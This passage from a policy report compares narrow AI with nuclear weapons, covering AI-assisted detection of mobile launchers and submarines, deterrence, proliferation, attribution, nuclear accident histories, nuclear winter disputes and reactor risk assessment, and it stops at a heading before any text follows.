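*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that nuclear forces are getting harder to hide, though the argument does not depend on AI alone. Lieber and Press argued that technology was undermining the two main ways states protect their arsenals, which are hardening, such as putting missiles in concrete silos, and concealment. According to a King's College London summary of the argument, more accurate weapons have weakened hardening, and a revolution in remote sensing has weakened concealment. Lieber and Press advised the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. That might strengthen America's position in a crisis, but it would also give rivals more reason to expand their forces or launch early.

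Narrow AI is well suited to finding mobile launchers. Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more satellite images and signals than its analysts can examine. He also says that China parades its launchers in public, so photographs for training a model are easy to obtain. He thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search.

The defender has cheap ways to make the search harder. Crews can hide launchers in tunnels or under bridges, move them at night or under cloud, cover stretches of road with netting, and build decoys. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but a survey for the US Air Force later found that most or all of these targets had been decoys or other vehicles. Software is much better now, but a defender can also test its decoys against modern recognition models.

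An attacker must also hit the launcher before it moves away. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck can travel almost seven kilometres in ten minutes. Geist and Lohn cite a RAND model in which the attacker knows exactly where a launcher was at the last update. If the warheads took ten minutes to arrive, the attacker would still need three of the US Navy's most powerful ones to cover the area the launcher could have reached. With cruise missiles fired from much closer, the attacker would need only one or two warheads.

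So an attacker would need weapons near the launchers as well as good software, and the defender would probably notice those weapons arriving. The defender might then feel it had to launch its missiles before they were destroyed. The attacker would be under pressure too, because its chance to strike might last only minutes. Geist and Lohn suggest that governments could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance from the launchers, which would limit the danger without anyone having to inspect an algorithm.

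### Submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find. They can patrol in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Navies mostly listen for them, but the sea distorts sound, shipping is making the oceans noisier, and submarines are becoming quieter. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide underwater.

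AI could pick out faint sounds that a human sonar operator would miss. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the technologies that analysts most often describe as threats to missile submarines, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, could improve detection. He expects the improvement to be incremental and considers a threat to these submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In a talk at MIT, Sanchez said that quantum sensors do not address what currently limits detection, and that lasers and sensors in space would need implausibly large advances.

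A more sensitive sonar model will also produce more false alarms, and an enemy can cause others by playing recordings of a submarine underwater. Stefanick argues that there are fundamental limits to what any algorithm can extract from sonar data. A single detection is also of little use, because the attacker would have to follow every submarine at once, possibly for weeks, and strike them all together. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be disastrous.

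Stefanick expects new sensors to protect submarines more than they threaten them, because a navy can install and maintain equipment more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's. American missile submarines rely on the size of the open ocean to stay hidden. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they stay closer to home, where ships, aircraft and attack submarines can defend them. He concludes that all three countries' submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

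Submarines have partly lost their stealth before. Winter-Levy says the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The advantage was never great enough for a disarming strike, but the episode shows that a country can be slow to fix a weakness in its nuclear forces, even when its survival may depend on them.

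A navy could also threaten missile submarines without intending to. Stefanick notes that in a conventional war, American operations against Chinese attack submarines could endanger the missile submarines in the same waters. China's leaders might then think the United States was trying to disarm them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most ambitious known project is China's "Transparent Ocean" programme. It would link seabed sensors, communications buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites to an AI system called the "Deep Blue Brain", which would combine their data. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission in February that the system was still being researched and prototyped. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought AI was unlikely to make the oceans transparent, partly because underwater communication is difficult.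 But he considered the programme a growing threat to American submarines near China.

In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a Chinese and Russian naval exercise in August 2025 as an early demonstration of an automated network of this kind. The two navies linked their communications and shared tracking data in real time. That is an important step, but finding an uncooperative missile submarine in the open ocean is much harder. Chinese researchers have also tested a magnetic sensor on a drone, but Horowitz says tracking submarines with it would require a huge network of sensors.

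Satellites have proved more useful against forces that are not hidden. During the 2026 war with Iran, the Chinese company MizarVision published satellite photographs of American ships and aircraft, and Iran later attacked some of the facilities and equipment shown in them, according to FlightGlobal. But a warship on the surface or an aircraft on a runway is far easier to find than a missile truck in a tunnel.

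Forecasts about submarines differ widely. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from Australia's National Security College, warned in its subtitle that the task of countering new detection technology "may be insuperable". In September 2025, an article from City St George's, University of London, predicted that even the quietest submarines would find it harder to stay hidden. Sanchez's later and more detailed technical review is better evidence than either prediction, but it relied on unclassified research on AI, and a navy that could reliably track missile submarines would have every reason to keep that secret.

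### The debate over mutual deterrence

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI probably won't end mutual deterrence. An attacker would have to find every submarine and launcher, destroy the silos and stop any surviving missiles, all without a realistic test. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons. To act on that claim, the president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, trusting that the system had identified every decoy. Both still expect fear of such systems to encourage an arms race.

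*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike could become realistic by the mid-2030s if one country gained a large lead in AI. Pimpale thinks the main obstacle has been cost rather than physics. Missile defence is unaffordable if it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but it would become affordable if AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. Cheaper engineering could also make it affordable to build large numbers of radar and laser satellites to detect submarines, and underwater drones to follow them.

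Sanchez's findings cast doubt on the satellites, because he thinks the necessary sensors are implausible in the foreseeable future at any price. Pimpale cites research showing that radar can detect a moving submarine's wake in certain conditions, but an attacker would need to detect every submarine in almost all conditions. Pimpale's argument also depends on general-purpose AI that can do the work of engineers, so it provides little evidence on whether a narrow detection system could upset deterrence by itself.

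Pimpale and his opponents agree that governments may react before anyone can carry out such a strike. Pimpale expects governments that fear for their deterrents to expand their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning, even before the satellites and interceptors are finished.

Rivals would see new satellites and seabed sensors being built and would have time to respond, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in the software that analyses data a country already collects. Winter-Levy thinks one side could then have an advantage for a time while the other did not know it needed new defences. A government aware of that possibility might also put its missiles on higher alert in response to a system that did not exist.

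## Destructive power, access and detection compared with nuclear weapons

Narrow AI has no destructive energy of its own and can do physical harm only through a weapon, an organism or some other system. If an AI system helped to start a nuclear war, for example, the nuclear weapons would cause the deaths. But software is much easier to copy than a warhead and much harder to count.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Narrow AI |
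|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | One bomb can destroy a city | Depends on what the AI controls or helps people make |
| Main obstacle to getting it | Fissile material | Varies by use: data, skilled people, weapons or laboratories |
| Making more | Each weapon needs more material | Copying the software costs almost nothing |
| Who has it | Nine states | Companies, universities, armies and individuals in many countries |
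| Detection | Large plants, tests and missile launches leave clear signs | Usually only the hardware is visible |
| Tracing an attack | Quick for most missiles | Often slow or disputed |
| Civilian use | Electricity, medicine and research | Most of the economy |

### Deaths from nuclear explosions

Only two nuclear attacks have taken place, and nobody knows exactly how many people they killed. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, finds that published figures cluster around two totals, about 110,000 and 210,000. American estimates from the 1940s gave about 70,000 deaths in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. In the 1970s, Japanese and international scientists added groups the Americans had missed, including commuters and Korean forced labourers, and arrived at 140,000 and 70,000.

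Both totals depend heavily on how many people were in the cities on those days, and Wellerstein sees no reason to think an average of the two would be more accurate. Stafford Warren, who led an early American count, told Congress that he could offer nothing "more than a guess". Even the higher total is about a fifth of the one million deaths used here as the threshold for a global catastrophe.

Hydrogen bombs made far larger death tolls possible. Burr (2023) describes a secret 1958 report on an imagined US-Soviet war. In the report, Soviet weapons with more than 130,000 times the combined power of the Hiroshima bomb killed 50 million Americans. The American counterattack killed 71 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies at once, and 196 million within 30 days. The report still concluded that the balance of strength would favour the United States afterwards.

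In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, estimated that a full attack under the existing war plan would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, half its population. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also reports estimates of 104 million deaths in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

Daniel Ellsberg, then a Pentagon adviser, reported a much higher estimate from the same year. Ellsberg (2023) recalls drafting a question that a White House official sent to the Joint Chiefs in President Kennedy's name, asking how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. They replied with a graph of deaths over time. Ellsberg later put their full estimate at roughly 600 million deaths, including those in other countries. Burr notes that the document has not been found in the archives.

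All these figures are planners' calculations, and some were deliberately incomplete. A 1969 study left out deaths from fire and radiation, and acknowledged that its totals were therefore too low. Arsenals have since shrunk, from a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 by the early 2020s, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*. The US government has released almost no death estimates from the 1980s or later.

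### Famine and the dispute over nuclear winter

In a nuclear war, hunger could kill many more people than the explosions. Soot from burning cities could rise above the weather and stay there for years, because rain would not wash it out. It would block sunlight, cool the ground and reduce harvests in countries far from the war. Scientists call the most severe version of this a nuclear winter.

The best-known estimates come from climate and crop researchers who modelled several imagined wars in 2022.

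| Imagined war | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons, with attacks on China and several US allies | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

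The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain that would normally go to livestock. The same researchers calculated that, even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, wasted none and gave people all the crops normally used as animal feed. They did not expect this to happen, but it means that political decisions could affect whether many of the 2.5 billion people in the middle row have enough to eat.

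Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reached a very different conclusion about the smallest of these wars. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, they simulated the fires themselves. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, so the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

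When Reisner and colleagues instead started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at high altitude, their results were similar to earlier studies'. The two sides therefore mostly agree about what soot would do at that altitude but disagree about how much would reach it. Nautilus Institute's *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict Between India and Pakistan* attributes the disagreement to how each side models the source of the soot and the kind of fire. The Los Alamos result also covers only a regional war, so it is limited evidence about the effects of thousands of larger weapons.

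Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He thinks institutional interests have influenced the debate. If nuclear winter is likely, a country that struck first could starve even if nobody retaliated, which weakens the case for first-strike weapons. But we can't determine how high soot would rise from where scientists work, and Ross accepts that some criticism of the civilian studies is fair.

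The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not choose between the two sides. The committee did no modelling and, as Congress had instructed, left out radioactive fallout. It found major uncertainties at every stage, including how much of a modern city would burn, and these accumulate from one stage to the next. It also thought a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than the full arsenal assumed in some earlier studies.

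A United Nations panel should report in 2027. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a notice for a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, says that no US federal agency has set up a research programme. Toon, a leading proponent of nuclear winter theory, thinks explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people and environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many.

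The dispute matters most for small wars. A war between India and Pakistan that directly killed 27 million people would far exceed the threshold of one million deaths, but nearly all the deaths would be in one region, so it might count as a global catastrophe only if famine followed. A large war between the United States and Russia would count even without famine.

### How much destruction AI could add

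The bomb dropped on Hiroshima released about as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT. An attacker would need 15 million drones, each carrying one kilogram of explosive, to deliver the same energy. Ukraine would take a year and a half to produce that many at its July 2026 rate.

The comparison understates the harm the drones could do, because most of a nuclear explosion's energy hits buildings and empty ground, while software could guide each drone to a person. AI increases the harm from a given amount of explosive by aiming it more accurately, but it cannot make the explosive more powerful, and people would still have to build, move and launch the drones.

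Disease is different because a pathogen multiplies, so the death toll need not depend on how much material an attacker starts with. An engineered pandemic is the most likely way narrow AI could contribute to deaths on the scale of a nuclear war without involving nuclear weapons, though the laboratory work required still makes one difficult to start.

Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that in October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* found a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century from nuclear war followed by global famine, and from the malicious use of AI, including to build biological weapons. The commission did not limit the AI threat to narrow systems, but its example of biological weapons still applies to them, because the AI would cause mass death through an organism.

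### Fissile material and software

The basic science of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, but fissile material is still very hard to make. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the form a bomb needs, and concentrating it takes a large specialised plant. Plutonium is so rare in nature that countries have to produce it in reactors and extract it from the used fuel.

The Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that made the fissile material. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4 percent.

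Later programmes were smaller. South Africa secretly built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s with far fewer people, then dismantled them. But this still took a national programme many years, and no terrorist group is known to have produced fissile material.

Difficulty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that there are only nine nuclear states because most governments weighed the drawbacks of building the weapons and decided against it. It also argues that a country willing to accept those drawbacks would succeed with time and luck. The difficulty of obtaining fissile material still helps limit proliferation, because a project that takes years and billions of dollars gives rivals time to notice it and the government time to change its mind.

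Software has no ingredient comparable to fissile material. Ten times as many warheads of the same design require ten times as much fissile material, but an army that has ten times as many drones can copy its target-recognition model to all of them for almost nothing. The owner of a stolen model may also never notice the theft, because the original is still there, whereas stolen plutonium leaves its owner with less.

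Maas and colleagues suggest that the need for large amounts of computing hardware and expert knowledge could slow the spread of many kinds of military AI. This argument is stronger for the largest general-purpose models than for specialised ones. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made protein structure prediction much more accurate. DeepMind compared the computing power used to train it to 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks. Many universities could afford that, although few had researchers as expert as DeepMind's.

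Data can be a bigger obstacle than chips. Anyone can download millions of photographs of ordinary cars, but infrared video of camouflaged military vehicles in snow is much scarcer. An army that has fought recently therefore has data that its rivals can't simply buy. Engineers must also fit the model to a particular sensor and test it outdoors, and they still need an aircraft or a laboratory to use it.

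Together these requirements can stop an amateur, but they vary by use, so governments have no single material to guard. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) concludes that the spread of AI is far harder to limit than that of nuclear weapons, because tens of firms and countries are developing it. Those numbers are too low for narrow AI, since biological design tools alone come from 76 countries.

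### Detecting a weapon and tracing an attack

Nuclear programmes are hard to hide completely. Satellites can photograph reactors and large plants under construction, and inspectors can count stored material and test dust for traces of uranium. Radiation sensors at ports and borders can find some smuggled material at close range. Seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive debris over the Pacific that revealed the first Soviet test within days, although Moscow had not announced it.

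Detection has also failed. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Syria had nearly finished a hidden reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007. But a reactor is a physical object in a particular place, and inspectors who visited the Syrian site the next year still found uranium particles.

Inspectors would have much less to look for with software. They could count the drones in a hangar, but as soon as they left, the owner could install software that selects targets. They could ask to examine the model, but the owner would fear they might find weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Even with full access, they could not reliably predict a learned model's behaviour from its millions of internal numbers. Satellites can spot the largest AI data centres by their size and cooling equipment, but many specialised models don't need data centres that large.

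Nuclear attacks are also usually easier to trace to the attacker. Infrared satellites can locate a missile launch within minutes, so a country that has them would know where most missiles came from. A missile from a submarine would be harder to trace, and a bomb hidden in a vehicle harder still. Scientists could compare the debris with samples of known nuclear material, but that would take time and might not give a clear answer.

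Attacks with software or drones have often taken longer to trace. The British and American governments took more than seven months to publicly blame the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles damaged two Saudi oil sites. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and UN investigators later concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack.

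Neither case depended on AI, but AI could make such investigations harder. Investigators who recovered software from a drone might learn which model had guided it but not who had used the model, especially if anyone could download it. After an engineered outbreak, investigators would first have to establish that the disease was not natural.

Uncertainty about the attacker weakens deterrence, because a government that expects to escape blame has much less reason to fear retaliation. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, and states have good reason to hide abilities such as fooling an enemy's targeting software. If a country demonstrates that it can do this, the enemy's engineers can start fixing the flaw. A nuclear test, by contrast, can prove that a weapon works without helping an enemy survive one.

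Nuclear winter could strengthen deterrence in a way that most uses of narrow AI would not. Ross describes the theory of "self-assured destruction", in which the climate effects of even a successful nuclear attack would devastate the country that launched it. The maker of a contagious pathogen would face a similar danger. A drone attack has no comparable effect on the attacker, so fear of such effects would do less to prevent one.

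### Civilian uses

Both technologies have peaceful as well as military uses. Nuclear reactors produce about 9 percent of the world's electricity, and hospitals use radioactive materials to diagnose and treat disease. Still, all but about 30 countries manage without nuclear power stations.

Narrow AI is much more widespread than nuclear technology. Banks use it to look for fraudulent payments, doctors to examine scans and forecasters to predict storms. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that a fifth of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, though that figure includes general-purpose models. A government could restrict enrichment plants without most businesses noticing, but broad restrictions on image recognition would affect factories, farms and hospitals.

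Maas and colleagues note that scholars often call AI a "general-purpose technology", meaning one that spreads across the whole economy, as electricity did. The methods for making narrow models fit this definition, even though a single narrow model does not. The same training technique can produce one model that finds tumours and another that finds tanks.

Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to tell apart in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure how much of a uranium sample is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. Inspectors have no comparable measurement to distinguish a model that counts tractors in satellite images from one that searches for missile launchers.

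RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against overstating how clear the line between peaceful and military nuclear activity was. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where that line fell, and governments had to negotiate it. This suggests that governments could negotiate limits for AI as well, though it would be harder because nuclear negotiators at least had quantities that both sides could measure.

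### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

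The statement compared how seriously governments should take the dangers, without claiming that AI works like a bomb. Because it concerned extinction, it applies only weakly to narrow AI. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, also named cyberattacks and weaponisation among the urgent risks. Both apply to narrow AI, but that doesn't show it could cause extinction.

Stanford researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. They think today's AI is more like nuclear winter, because it disrupts global systems through complicated chains of effects that are hard to predict. Their examples include disinformation and social media algorithms that increase polarisation.

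This comparison fits Facebook's ranking system, trading algorithms and software that finds missile launchers, because any deaths they contribute to are indirect. It fits autonomous drones badly, because they kill people immediately and obviously.

The comparison is not reassuring, because indirect effects can be worse than direct ones. In the largest war in the 2022 study, hunger threatens about 15 times as many people as the explosions kill. Researchers can calculate how soot would affect harvests, and when they disagree about how high it rises, they can look for evidence. Nobody has a comparable model of how a ranking algorithm could lead to millions of deaths.

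Other critics would drop the nuclear comparison, at least as a guide to policy. Wired-Gov's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that the comparison distorts the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. The 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists finds more differences than similarities and recommends studying efforts to control cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons instead.

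These objections are especially strong for narrow AI. An aircraft's flight software and a protein-design model fail in different ways and need different experts to check them. Biological weapons are a closer match than nuclear weapons for some of the problems, because pathogens can multiply and a small laboratory is easier to hide than a uranium plant. Asterisk nevertheless argues that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, though flawed, may offer useful guidance for AI.

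The critics mainly argue about how to control AI, and they could be right about that even if some uses of it are extremely dangerous. Their objections also have little bearing on AI in nuclear warning systems, where the possible death toll is that of a nuclear war, regardless of how much the software resembles a bomb.

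## Accident records and probability estimates compared

The accident record for nuclear technology goes back more than 70 years, much further than the record for narrow AI. Neither technology has caused a global catastrophe by accident, so comparisons of the two risks have to rely on smaller accidents, engineering calculations and expert opinion, none of which directly measures the probability of a catastrophe.

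### Nuclear weapon accidents

The Pentagon has published summaries of 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints them with critical comments. None of the accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Most were aircraft crashes or fires, or involved a crew dropping a bomb to save a troubled aircraft. Less serious incidents were far more common. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

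In the early 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear core separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not set off a nuclear explosion. Later in the decade, the United States began sealing the core inside the weapon. Sealed weapons were ready to use at once, but their safety now depended on switches. In 1958, an officer assured President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

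On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) puts the potential blast at 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. One bomb's parachute opened, and the aircraft's breakup started the sequence that normally leads to detonation. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms either failed or operated as they would in a real attack. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch still set to "safe", prevented the explosion.

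The other bomb fell without a parachute. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the impact turned the bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts the bomb needed to detonate.

Both safety design and luck protected the people of North Carolina at Goldsboro. The switch on the first bomb worked, but *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) quotes engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who knew of some 30 incidents in which the same kind of switch had operated by accident.

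In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refuelling aircraft over Palomares, in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four nuclear bombs went off on the ground and scattered radioactive material. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation, and took until April to recover another bomb from the sea. Two years later, a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed and burned near the Thule radar base in Greenland, contaminating the ice. The next day the air force permanently ended its round-the-clock flights of armed bombers, which had been one of the main ways a nuclear weapon could end up in a crash.

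### Designing weapons to fail safely

In 1968 the Pentagon set a limit of one in a million on the chance that an accident would cause a nuclear explosion. In normal conditions the limit was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* lists essentially the same limits for today's weapons. An earlier military study had put the acceptable rate at one accidental explosion of an atomic bomb every 125 years, on the theory that the public would tolerate such accidents about as often as major natural disasters.

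Sandia's engineers could not show that existing weapons met the new limits. Too few accidents had happened to calculate a failure rate, and the engineers could not test every possible kind of accident. When they heated and crushed components, they found that melting circuit boards could form new connections and that switches could close by themselves. They displayed the burnt parts to persuade visiting officials.

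Designers then changed nuclear weapons so that they would fail in predictable ways. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that cause detonation. A "strong link" in the barrier opens only for a complicated signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs to work, and it breaks in a fire before the barrier does.

Two safety systems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents will both fail once in a million only if their failures are independent. Weaver, who worked at Sandia, acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

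Adoption was slow, and only half of the American stockpile had the new design by 1990. The armed forces worried that an extra safety device might stop a weapon from working in war. In the 1970s, officials who knew of safety problems chose further study and gradual improvement, partly because no accidental nuclear explosion had occurred. Accidents continued, and in 2008 a maintenance crew in Wyoming discovered that a fire had burned unnoticed in a missile silo five days earlier, though it had not damaged the warhead.

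### Deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 killed two workers, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within weeks. Estimates of the total death toll range from a few hundred to more than 90,000.

Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* gives a best approximation of 300 to 500 deaths from Chernobyl. Most of these deaths were from thyroid cancer among people who were children at the time, many of whom drank contaminated milk. In 2005, a UN-backed team of more than 100 scientists estimated that the eventual total could reach 4,000, according to a press release reprinted in Scoop's *Chernobyl*. The World's *Radiation, Risk and the “Linear No-Threshold” Model* (2013) contrasts that figure with estimates of about 27,000 from a physicist at the Union of Concerned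 Scientists and at least 90,000 from Greenpeace.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different people. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* that the UN figure includes only the most exposed people, although fallout reached much of Europe.

Sources also differ over the risk from very small doses. The linear no-threshold model assumes that every extra unit of radiation adds the same risk of cancer, however low the dose. Suppose fallout gave each of 100 million people an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer. The model predicts 10,000 deaths, but perhaps 20 million would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra deaths. The UN's scientific committee on radiation does not expect health effects in the general population. The Ecologist's *Chernobyl* replies that the model could also be too optimistic, and quotes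 an American scientific review that allowed for errors in either direction.

An earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation and 2,313 to the stress and disruption of evacuation. More than 160,000 people left the area, some of them from hospitals and care homes. The evacuation deaths are hard to separate from the effects of the tsunami, and nobody knows how many people would have died if everyone had stayed.

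Even the 90,000 estimate for Chernobyl is less than a tenth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. Nuclear power also looks safe relative to the electricity it produces. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Nuclear plants had generated roughly 95,000 terawatt-hours by the early 2020s. (One terawatt-hour is about what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.)

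| Assumed deaths from Chernobyl | Total with Fukushima | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 433 | 2,747 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 6,314 | 0.07 |
| 27,000 | 29,314 | 0.3 |
| 90,000 | 92,314 | 1.0 |

The usual estimate for coal is about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, so coal is far deadlier than nuclear power even on the highest estimate of deaths from Chernobyl. That figure comes from European plants with good pollution controls and is probably too low for the world as a whole. An average over past electricity production can't rule out a much worse reactor accident in the future.

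### What AI incident databases count

Nobody can calculate a similar rate for AI, because nobody records how often people use it. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects reports of harm or near harm, mostly from the news. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group those about the same event. The OECD runs another monitor that searches news articles automatically.

Grey and Segerie mention car crashes, biased hiring and leaks of personal data among the harms in the AI Incident Database. They also reproduce a chart of "incidents and controversies" whose notable cases include a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering and the use of AI in American prisons to monitor inmates' calls. A fatal crash and an embarrassing chatbot reply can each count as one incident, so a rising total does not necessarily mean AI is doing more damage.

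Journalists are more likely to report a strange failure in a familiar product than a routine error in a warehouse. They also fail to cover most military accidents and almost all near misses. Most of the coverage is probably in English. By contrast, airlines must report serious incidents, and investigators know how many flights took place.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, are among the deadliest accidents in the AI Incident Database, although the software was rule-based. AI may have contributed to more deaths in war and ethnic violence, but the size of its contribution is uncertain, as with Facebook's ranking system in Myanmar.

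Gaza is another disputed case. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a machine-learning system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Nobody has published a count of the deaths that resulted from Lavender's output. These deaths wouldn't belong in a tally of accidents anyway, because the attacks were deliberate.

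Automated systems have also harmed many people without direct violence. Under Australia's rule-based "Robodebt" scheme, the government unlawfully demanded about A$1.8 billion from some 433,000 people who had received welfare payments.

### How reactor engineers calculate risk

Severe reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency just by counting them. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps that are common enough to measure. The main result is the core-damage frequency, which is how many times per year a reactor's fuel is expected to overheat enough to be seriously damaged.

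An event tree begins with a fault and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. With invented numbers, one path through a tree might look like this:

| Event | Probability at this step | Frequency per reactor-year so far |
|---|---|---|
| The grid stops supplying power | (starting fault) | 1 in 20 |
| Both emergency generators fail | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| A steam-driven pump fails too | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40,000 |
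| Nobody restores power in time | 1 in 5 | 1 in 200,000 |

Engineers add up all the paths that end in core damage to get the total frequency.

The probability at each step comes from a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. Suppose each of two generators has a 2 percent chance of not starting and a 1 percent chance of stopping early. Either fault would disable a generator, so each fails about 3 percent of the time. The chance that both fail independently is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09 percent. If they share a fuel supply that fails 0.9 percent of the time, the chance of losing both is about 1 percent. A second fuel supply would therefore help much more than a third generator.

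The arithmetic can greatly understate the risk if it leaves out a shared cause of failure. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded generators, batteries and electrical equipment together. In the invented example, a wave that disabled everything once in 1,000 years would damage the core 200 times as often as the path in the table.

The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the best-known early assessment, estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. But the study had also drawn attention to small leaks and operator error, which regulators had neglected, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

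American regulators use a guideline of one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which at that rate would mean about two accidents. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Chance could easily account for the difference, although the count would be higher if it included each of the three cores damaged at Fukushima and the accidents at smaller or experimental reactors.

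### Whether the method works for AI

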